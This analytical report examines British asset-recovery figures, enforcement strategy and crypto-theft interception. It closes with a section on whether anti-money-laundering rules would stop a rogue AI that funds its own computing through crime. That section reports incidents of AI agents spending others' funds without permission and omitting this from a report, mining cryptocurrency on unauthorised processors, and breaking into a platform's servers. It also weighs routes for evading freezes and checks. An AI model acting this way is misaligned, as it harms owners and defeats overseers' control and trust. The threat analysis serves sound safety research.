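Spotlight on Corruption argues that Britain has neglected criminal money. Its report *Forging a Virtuous Circle* (Bolton-Jones) describes agencies that lack money, struggle to keep specialist staff and use outdated technology. Convictions in standalone money-laundering cases fell by 44 percent between the year to March 2018 and the year to March 2023. The group's latest statement, *Civil society statement on the publication of the Economic Crime Plan* (Kambo, 2026), adds that Britain has only ever convicted one company of money laundering.

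Recoveries show no clear sign of growth over the six years to March 2026, though Taylor takes the latest rise as a sign that giving the work priority "is starting to pay off". The 57 percent increase over five years (29 percent after inflation) starts from a year that was unusually poor because COVID-19 restrictions disrupted investigations and trials. Bolton-Jones gives £358.4 million for the following year, more than the £345.3 million recovered in the year to March 2026. His figures and the latest official ones put recoveries at about £920 million in the three years to March 2023 and about £876 million in the three years after that. This fall may not be real, because the Home Office revises its figures and warns against combining those from different bulletins.

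Bank account forfeitures are better evidence for the campaigners. The figures in *Proceeds of crime recovered* allow a breakdown by size:

| Account forfeitures | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under £1 million | 1,118 cases, £51.1 million | 1,489 cases, £67.1 million |
| £1 million or more | 5 cases, £13.9 million | 8 cases, £33.3 million |
| Total | 1,123 cases, £65.0 million | 1,497 cases, £100.4 million |

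Large cases account for more than half of the increase, but there were only three more of them than the year before. The growth in small cases is more informative, because the police won a third more of them and their average value stayed at about £45,000. If the police had been running out of accounts worth pursuing, the extra cases would probably have been smaller. This is only one year's change, and total forfeitures were still below the £194.8 million of the year to March 2022.

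The value of restraint orders rose by 37 percent in the latest year, but *Proceeds of crime denied* shows that their number has hardly changed since 2021. Nearly 90 percent of the increase came from high-value orders. Investigators may have chosen richer targets, or a few large cases may have reached court in the same year.

Making a crime a political priority doesn't necessarily increase recoveries quickly. The government has prioritised people smuggling, but recoveries in these cases fell from about £1.8 million to £975,000 in the year to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Annexes* (2026). The sums are small, however, and some relate to older cases.

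The choice of target may matter more than the amount of effort. In October 2026, officers visited or raided 3,029 premises in one phase of Operation Machinize, a campaign against criminal businesses on high streets. They made 349 arrests and seized £2.2 million in cash, according to EconoTimes' *UK Government Says It Launched Economic Crime Plan on Dec. 3* (2026). Operation Destabilise, which pursued Russian laundering networks, led to 119 arrests and seizures of more than £25 million in cash and crypto in under a year, according to the Home Office. Destabilise seized about £210,000 per arrest, compared with £6,300 in the Machinize phase. The high street raids had other aims, such as closing sham shops, so the lower figure doesn't mean they failed.

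### Unexplained wealth orders

The value of property under investigation through unexplained wealth orders rose most sharply, from £1.8 million to £451.5 million in a year. Such an order requires a person or company to explain how they obtained their property. If they don't answer and have no reasonable excuse, the property is presumed recoverable, and the agency can ask the High Court for an order to recover it.

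The orders had a poor record before this. Spotlight on Corruption's *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025) counts eight known cases in the first seven years, although the government had predicted 20 a year. Four succeeded and brought in an estimated £43.1 million. (One of the report's headings gives £23.1 million, but only the higher figure matches its calculation that the orders produced 2.3 percent of all recoveries.)

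An agency that loses such a case may have to pay the owner's legal costs, which can be very large when the owner is rich. Taylor credits the revival to new protection against these costs, which would support the view that law and incentives hold agencies back. But Parliament limited these costs for unexplained wealth orders in 2022, and three years later agencies were still using the orders on only £1.8 million of property. The protection may have been necessary for the increase, but something else must explain its timing. The official figures don't give the number of cases, so a single large investigation could account for most of the increase.

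None of the £451.5 million counts as recovered. Courts had frozen £431.7 million under interim orders, which agencies seek alongside unexplained wealth orders. If the state eventually won all of this frozen money and received it over six years, recoveries would rise by about £72 million a year. That would add at most 0.3 percentage points to the British rate of 1.6 percent, and probably less, because some of the money is likely to have come from crimes outside England and Wales.

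### The 2026 strategy

In September 2026 the government launched its first strategy devoted to money laundering and asset recovery. It promises 500 new officers for the police, the National Crime Agency and the Crown Prosecution Service. It also plans to put lawyers, accountants and company formation agents under the Financial Conduct Authority. According to RUSI's *Unfinished Business*, this would add about 60,000 firms to those the authority oversees.

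Official documents give different figures for total investment from 2026 to 2029. The Home Office announced £500 million over three years from the economic crime levy, a charge on firms that AML rules cover. EconoTimes found totals of both £500 million and at least £550 million in official documents, and could not resolve the difference. Both may be correct if the larger figure includes money from other sources. The Treasury minister's phrase, "over £500 million", fits either figure.

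The previous plan, from 2023, promised 475 investigators and £400 million over three years, and aimed to recover an extra £1 billion over a decade (FF News' *UK Unveils Economic Crime Plan 2 to Bolster Fight Against Financial Crime*). The new money is 25 to 38 percent more a year before inflation, although the earlier sum also had to cover fraud and sanctions. The levy would have to provide much more than before, since £500 million over three years is £167 million a year, and agencies spent £96.9 million of levy money in the year to March 2025, according to a law firm's article, Gherson's *The Economic Crime Levy Report 2024–25* (2026).

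Whether the 2023 plan worked depends on how much the authorities would have recovered without it. To reach the extra £1 billion at a steady pace, they needed to be £300 million ahead after three years. If they would otherwise have recovered £236 million a year, the median for the seven years to March 2024, they are about £170 million ahead. If they would have recovered as much each year as in the year before the plan, they are almost £150 million behind. New investigators take time to train and large cases take years, so some of the benefit may still be to come.

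Critics doubt that the funding will last. Kambo (2026) objects in *New money laundering strategy should be boosted by recycling criminal assets* that an annual levy leaves agencies unsure of their future budgets, which makes it hard to recruit and keep specialists. The government published a wider Economic Crime Plan on 3 December. Hanson, the minister responsible, said in a speech that day (*Economic Crime Plan launched*, 2026) that the government was also assessing whether to pay people who report economic crime.

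### Paying agencies from what they recover

Under a scheme that began in 2006, Britain already gives roughly half of the money it recovers to the police, prosecutors, courts and other agencies that helped to recover it. The rest goes to central government. The agencies received £129.6 million in the year to March 2026, according to the Home Office's *Asset Recovery Incentivisation Scheme* (2026).

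Agencies that answered a survey accounted for £121.5 million of scheme money in the year to March 2025. They spent 55 percent of it on asset recovery, mostly on salaries. Another 20 percent went into general budgets, where nobody could trace it. One agency returned £10.9 million because it arrived too late in the financial year to spend. Bolton-Jones also found that a police force had used scheme money for a yacht race between forces.

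His more serious charge is that the scheme favours easy cases. A single search that turns up a pile of cash can earn an agency more than a long investigation with a modest result. Each agency also keeps more when fewer take part. If £50,000 of a recovered £100,000 goes back to agencies, a police force that forfeits a bank account without help from other agencies could receive the full £50,000. If it shared the money equally with prosecutors and the courts after a conviction, it would get about £17,000. The Serious Fraud Office left the scheme in 2014, partly over concern that agencies might seem to pursue cases for profit, though it received a large payment in the year to March 2025.

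The pattern of recoveries fits this charge but is weak evidence for it. Cases under £1 million produced about 80 percent of confiscation and forfeiture receipts in the latest year, and forfeitures grew while confiscation receipts fell. The pattern would look similar if agencies had no financial motive, because small cases are far more common and forfeiture doesn't require a conviction. A fairer test would compare the cases an agency chose before and after it joined or left the scheme.

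Campaigners want the government to return more of the money, and cite high yields from earlier spending. Bolton-Jones reports that special teams enforcing unpaid confiscation orders bring in £15 for every £1 invested. Nobody seems to expect the new £500 million to match that rate, which would produce £2.5 billion a year for three years, more than seven times what the authorities recover now. The 2023 plan sought £1 billion from £400 million, or £2.50 for each £1. The enforcement teams' work is easier because a court has already ordered the offender to pay, and further spending would probably have to go on harder cases.

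### Limits that effort may not move

Some limits on recovery would remain even if agencies had all the staff they wanted. A court may be unable to link the money to a crime, the money may be in a country that doesn't cooperate, or the offender may have spent it.

Even if offenders in England and Wales saved only a quarter of their estimated £15.9 billion in profit and spent the rest, the authorities could in principle take £4 billion, or 18 percent of gross proceeds. They actually take 1.6 percent, so the low rate must be mostly due to causes other than offenders' spending.

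The difficulty of proving cases is a more plausible obstacle. In bribery and corruption cases, British authorities had £33.2 million restrained in the year to March 2026 but recovered only £388,000 through confiscation and forfeiture. The two sums cover different cases, and a few large cases dominate the totals. Still, bribery and corruption cases are often slow and difficult, and only 29 convictions for Bribery Act offences were secured that year.

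Governments can change the law to make proof easier. Ireland set up its Criminal Assets Bureau in 1996, bringing together police, tax and welfare officials. The bureau can ask the High Court to take property that probably came from crime, even if no one has been convicted. Italian courts can confiscate the property of suspected mafia members if it is out of proportion to their lawful income and they cannot show a legitimate source. Britain now has similar powers, at least in civil cases, and 56 percent of the money it recovered in the year to March 2026 came through procedures that don't require a conviction. Copying Ireland or Italy would therefore change less in Britain now than it would have 30 years ago.

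A lower standard of proof also takes more money from innocent people. Suppose the police freeze 100 accounts of £45,000 each, and the evidence makes it 60 percent likely that each one holds criminal money. A court that requires only a probability above one half would order all of them forfeited. If the estimates are accurate, the state would take £2.7 million from criminals and £1.8 million from honest customers. Most people would want their government to protect those customers, even if that meant taking less criminal money.

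Foreign cooperation is partly outside any one government's control. When Britain recovers assets jointly with another country, the two normally split them equally, according to the Home Office's *International asset recovery*. A British recovery rate based only on the money Britain keeps can therefore leave out half of what the offender lost.

### What doubling or tripling recoveries would do

Even a very successful strategy would leave the rate low.

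| British recoveries | Amount | Share of gross proceeds (£21.9 billion) | Share of profit (at most £15.9 billion) | Share of money that may be laundered through the UK (£100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2026 | £345 million | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.35% |
| Doubled | £691 million | 3.2% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Tripled | £1,036 million | 4.7% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

To double recoveries, each of the 500 new officers would have to bring in about £690,000 a year beyond what the authorities already collect. At the inflation-adjusted growth rate of the past five years, doubling would take almost 14 years, and that rate overstates underlying growth because it is measured from the pandemic. Doubling recoveries would double the interception rate only if criminal income didn't grow in the meantime.

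Even if recoveries tripled, offenders would still keep more than 95 percent of their gross proceeds. More staff could therefore make a large difference to police budgets and to some victims without changing the critics' basic finding.

### How to tell a lack of effort from a ceiling

The government could test which explanation matters more by sending the 500 new officers first to randomly chosen regions and comparing recoveries there with those elsewhere. If staff shortages are the main limit, recoveries should rise roughly in line with the number of investigators, and each case should bring in about as much as before. If the main limit is difficulty of proof or missing money, the new officers would open more cases but recover less from each. Researchers would need to wait several years for the cases to reach confiscation.

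Agencies could also record why they failed to recover each asset they had identified, which the published totals can't show. They might have dropped the case for lack of staff, lost in court, received no answer from a foreign government or found the account empty.

The £431.7 million of property now under unexplained wealth orders will provide a smaller test. If the courts return most of it to its owners, that would suggest that agencies had not brought such cases because the evidence was weak. If the state wins most of it, agencies had probably been leaving alone large fortunes that they could have taken.

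## What the figures imply for an AI operating outside the law

Suppose an AI system acts without its developer's authority, obtains money by crime, and tries to keep and spend it, especially on the computing power it needs to run. Criminals as a group keep about 99 percent of their money, but this is weak evidence that AML rules would fail to stop the AI. Interception rates measure how much money offenders lose, and an AI could keep nearly all its money and still be unable to buy what it needs. The rules may still fail to stop it, at least from building up a balance.

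### The scenario so far

METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do on their own, described the scenario in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. Copies of a model would run on computers that its developer doesn't control, earn money, for example through fraud, and spend it on computing to run more copies. METR analyzed each step and saw no decisive barrier to future models growing into a large population this way once they were capable enough.

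*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested some of these steps. The best models of the time could often obtain computing from cloud providers but struggled to pass identity checks, which are central to AML rules. Models have become much more capable since, so a failure in early 2025 is weak evidence that they would fail today.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats loss of control as a hypothesised risk, according to a summary by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers. In that scenario, at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control may be expensive or impossible.

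Some incidents in 2026 resemble parts of the scenario. In June, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app and run it on a test network, which charges fees in test tokens. The model had no permission to spend any. It found someone else's funded account, paid the fees from it and left the spending out of its final report. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this three months later, during an audit. The tokens had almost no cash value, and the model took them to finish its task, not to save them. OpenAI was more worried about the reasoning in the logs, where the model treated harm being unlikely as a substitute for the owner's permission.

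Other incidents involved computing instead of money. Without being told to, an experimental agent called ROME used processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by doing calculations (Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran code on its servers. AML rules don't apply to computing that nobody pays for. An AI that could steal enough of it would need little money, and computer security would be the only obstacle.

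There seems to be no public case of an AI that supported itself on criminal money.

### What the 99 percent leaves out

An interception rate covers only crimes that produced money. Suppose 1,000 people each plan a fraud worth 25,000. Banks refuse accounts to 300 of them and block the payments of another 200, and 100 more give up because the fraud looks too difficult. The other 400 take 10 million in total, of which the police recover 100,000. The interception rate is 1 percent, but 60 percent of the attempts failed, and the failure rate matters more to somebody planning a new attempt.

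Nobody knows how many attempts fail. The number could be small, since a person turned away by one bank may get an account at another. Tougher enforcement against American banks after 2012 had no measurable effect on crime in drug trafficking counties, which suggests that the rules discourage few people already committed to crime, though they may discourage more beginners. The people who remain have mostly settled on methods that work, and the 99 percent figure is an average over those people.

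An AI might choose its methods as well as an experienced criminal does, or better. If so, it would be more comparable to the hackers linked to North Korea than to the average offender. The security firm CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* counts 656 security incidents in the crypto industry in 2025, with total losses of $3.4 billion. The North Korean-linked hackers carried out only 79 of them, or 12 percent, but took about 60 percent of the money.

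The rate also counts money that offenders have already spent. British authorities recover about 1.6 percent of gross criminal proceeds, but perhaps 3.5 to 8.7 percent of what offenders save. An AI has no living expenses and could save or reinvest everything, so the higher rates are a better guide to what it would lose. This correction doesn't change much by itself, because an operation that loses 9 percent of its savings can carry on.

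Finally, most interception rates combine all kinds of crime, including drug dealing, which earns much of its income in cash. Cash can stay out of banks for years. An AI cannot hold banknotes without a human helper, so it would have to rely on electronic money, which leaves records. This could make its money easier to trace than a typical dealer's.

### How an AI differs from a human offender

Prison does not threaten an AI, and this may be its largest difference from a human criminal. For the hypothetical dealer deciding whether his crime paid, the risk of punishment was equivalent to losing 200,000 a year, while confiscation cost him only 10,000, so most of the deterrence disappears without the punishment. The authorities could still try to shut the AI down, but nobody knows whether that prospect would affect its behaviour.

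The people who help such an AI can still go to prison. Even North Korea's state-backed hackers rely on outsiders for part of the work. The tracing firm TRM Labs found that they increasingly left the "cash-out" stage to Chinese underground brokers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft*. An AI that needed brokers would have to pay them for their risk and trust them not to keep the money or go to the police. A broker who did either would have little to fear from a client without a body or a legal identity.

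An AI would also depend on people for bank accounts, because an account has to be in the name of a person or a company. The police can question that person or the company's directors. If the police froze the money, no court would recognise the AI as its owner, so somebody else would have to claim it and explain where it came from. Civil forfeiture, which needs no conviction, might therefore be easier against an AI's money than against a dealer's, provided the authorities could find it.

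If an AI rents computing, which is its main expense, the supplier can also cut off access at any time, even after payment. Most criminal spending, such as a drug dealer's restaurant meals, doesn't leave the seller with that control.

The size of the purchase may also draw attention to the AI, unlike the small cash purchases an offender can make at a supermarket. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each AI chip, ten chips running all year would cost about $175,000, and 10,000 would cost about $175 million. Plenty of ordinary businesses spend the smaller sum. A new customer who wanted to spend the larger sum quickly would attract attention, at least from the supplier's sales staff, because a firm that commits that much equipment wants to know whether the customer can keep paying.

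But AML duties generally fall on banks, crypto exchanges and certain professions, not on firms that rent out computing. If a supplier asked questions, it would mostly be out of commercial caution or for its own fraud checks. If suppliers took payment without asking who was paying, much of this barrier would disappear.

### Stolen, frozen and still usable

Large crypto thefts are the nearest available comparison to an AI operating outside the law. The offenders work online and hold electronic money, and many of them work for North Korea and are largely out of reach of foreign police.

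On 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group. Elliptic, a firm that traces crypto transactions, valued it at $6.43 billion. Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) gives Elliptic's figures for where the money was about three weeks later:

| Where the money was | Amount | Share of the theft |
|---|---|---|
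| Frozen or seized | $2.85 billion | 44% |
| Still in wallets linked to the theft | $2.35 billion | 37% |
| The remainder | $1.23 billion | 19% |

The remainder is what is left after subtracting the other two amounts. Some of it has gone through services that make money harder to trace, and changes in crypto prices could account for part of it.

The 44 percent is more than 200 times the 0.2 percent that UNODC estimated for the world, but it measures only the first stage. *Binance hack recovery* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that Binance received its first returned money on 2 December, about $27.8 million, or 0.4 percent of the theft. The interception rate for this crime is therefore 44 percent or 0.4 percent, depending on the stage measured.

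Official figures also make the stages hard to separate. The Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) puts the amount frozen, seized "and/or" returned at over $2.9 billion, without a breakdown. The more than $1.1 billion it seeks to forfeit is not additional to that total. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that the claim concerns assets already under restriction, and that a company may freeze a balance before a court restrains it and prosecutors try to forfeit it. Binance also obtained an order from a court in Abu Dhabi to freeze up to $6.5 billion, but nobody has found that much.

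Speed explains much of the freezing. One company blocked stolen tokens on one network 37 minutes after they arrived, which it could do because it had issued them. The issuer of a stablecoin, a token kept at a fixed value such as one dollar, can stop particular tokens from moving. Bitcoin and ether have no such issuer, and they make up most of the $2.35 billion that the thieves still hold. The 44 percent therefore depends partly on which assets the exchange happened to hold. Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that a senior American official nevertheless said his division had immediately halted about half of the theft.

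For an AI, the most interesting finding may be about the money that nobody froze. The thieves kept $2.35 billion, enough to rent about 134,000 AI chips for a year at $2 an hour. Three weeks later, Elliptic saw few signs that they had turned it into cash they could use. They may have been waiting, so this doesn't show that they were unable to convert it.

The Bybit theft of February 2025 went better for the thieves. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) warned within days that they were already moving the money and would probably convert it to ordinary currency eventually. According to the crypto data site COIN360, security firms have since found that more than $1 billion, roughly two-thirds of the total, was laundered. COIN360 also cites CertiK's finding that thieves in one major case laundered 86 percent of the money within a month. "Laundered" here seems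 to mean moved in ways that obscure the money's origin, so these figures don't show how much the thieves spent.

Intervention may be getting faster. Global Ledger, another tracing firm, found that victims disclosed thefts after an average of 17.7 hours in the first half of 2026, down from 37.2 hours, and that recoveries improved.

Binance's research arm estimated that about 11 percent of illicit crypto flows in 2025 were seized or frozen, 55 times the rate for criminal money outside crypto (ChainCatcher). Binance has an interest in that conclusion. The multiple also implies a rate of 0.2 percent for criminal money outside crypto, which matches UNODC's figure from 2011. Estimates of illicit crypto usually count only the flows that analysts have linked to crime. If analysts have missed half of the illicit flows, the true rate is about 5.5 percent, which would still be well above the usual figures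 for criminal money in general.

None of these thefts is a precedent for an AI acting alone. Elliptic's early report on the Binance case contained no evidence that AI agents had made the decisions, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). A theft of $6 billion also gets far more attention than the smaller frauds an AI might commit. Investigators who froze 44 percent of the $6 billion might freeze almost none of the money from those frauds.

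### How a 1 percent loss can end an operation

A yearly loss rate measures how much money is lost on average, which can be very different from the chance that a freeze ends an operation.

The table shows three possible outcomes over a year for 100 hypothetical criminal operations, each holding $1 million, including $10,000 in the account it uses to pay suppliers.

| What the authorities take | Total taken | Interception rate | Operations that end |
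|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 from the savings of every operation | $1,000,000 | 1% | 0 |
| Everything that one operation has | $1,000,000 | 1% | 1 |
| The payment accounts of 60 operations | $600,000 | 0.6% | 60 |

In the last case, the suppliers stop serving the 60 operations when the payments stop. The interception rate is the lowest of the three, although the authorities have ended more than half of the operations. They took $10,000 from each and left $990,000 untouched.

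Small chances also add up. If an operation pays for its computing every week, and each payment has a 1 percent chance of leading to a freeze that ends it, the chance that it ends within a year is:

**1 − 0.99⁵² = 41%**

Over two years the chance is 65 percent, assuming the risk is the same every week and one week's result doesn't affect the next.

All of this assumes that a freeze ends an operation permanently. If the operations in the last row could use their remaining $990,000 to start again within a week, the freezes would cause only 60 short interruptions. Human criminals often start again, because they still have friends, memories and somewhere to live. An AI whose computing stopped could recover only if another copy were running elsewhere or a person restarted it. A single copy might therefore be much more fragile than a drug dealer, while a large number of copies might be much less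 fragile.

### Building up money and spending it

The argument that AML rules are a weak barrier to accumulating money holds up fairly well, because offenders still keep most of what they save after every correction to the figures. The Binance thieves still held over a third of what they stole, even with the FBI and several tracing firms watching them. Regulated exchanges also let some criminal money through. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, found that accounts at the American exchange Coinbase had sent more than $700,000 to an address that the US Treasury attributes to a launderer for a Mexican drug cartel. The average rate of confiscation would probably be little threat to an AI that only wanted to accumulate money and could wait.

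It is harder to judge how well the rules would prevent an AI from spending the money on computing at scale. An AI would have to deal with identifiable suppliers, who could ask questions before a large sale and cut off service afterwards, and it would probably need people and accounts along the way. These are good reasons to expect more resistance than a dealer meets when paying rent, but they don't show that the resistance would be enough. Hardly any of it would appear in an interception rate, which counts seized money and not refused sales.

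The two conclusions are compatible, and their relevance depends on how much computing power the AI needs. A few chips cost so little that paying for them would hardly be an obstacle, while an AI trying to rent tens of thousands would have to get past several firms with reason to ask questions. It might also avoid having to pay by stealing computing power or persuading someone with a lawful business to buy it. Stricter payment checks could push it towards either option, much as stricter banking rules have pushed some criminal money into other assets.

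### Evidence that would decide

A controlled trial would be the most direct test. With the agreement of banks, exchanges and cloud firms, a government institute could give AI agents lawful money and have them try to open accounts and buy computing, while human testers tried the same. The institute would record how often attempts failed and at what purchase size, and keep the details confidential. AML and supplier checks together would be a real barrier to growth if the agents succeeded with small purchases but nearly always failed with large ones, but not if they succeeded at every size. The earlier tests of whether a model could pass an identity check are too old and too narrow to settle this.

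Banks and exchanges could also publish how many applications they refuse, how many payments they block and, where they can find out, how many of those customers got through elsewhere. These figures would include failed attempts, which interception rates leave out. Cloud firms could do the same for customers they reject or disconnect.

The stolen Binance money is another test, already under way. If tracing firms find in a year or two that the thieves have spent most of the $2.35 billion, stolen money is easier to use than it looked in November 2026. If most of it is still in the same wallets, the thieves either chose to wait or couldn't spend it, and it would take evidence from the brokers to tell which.

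Investigators could also track online fraud groups after a freeze, recording how much money each group lost, how long it stopped working, and whether it came back. The low interception rate is a fair guide to what a freeze achieves if groups that lose 1 percent of their money typically return within days, but it badly understates the effect if many of them never return.
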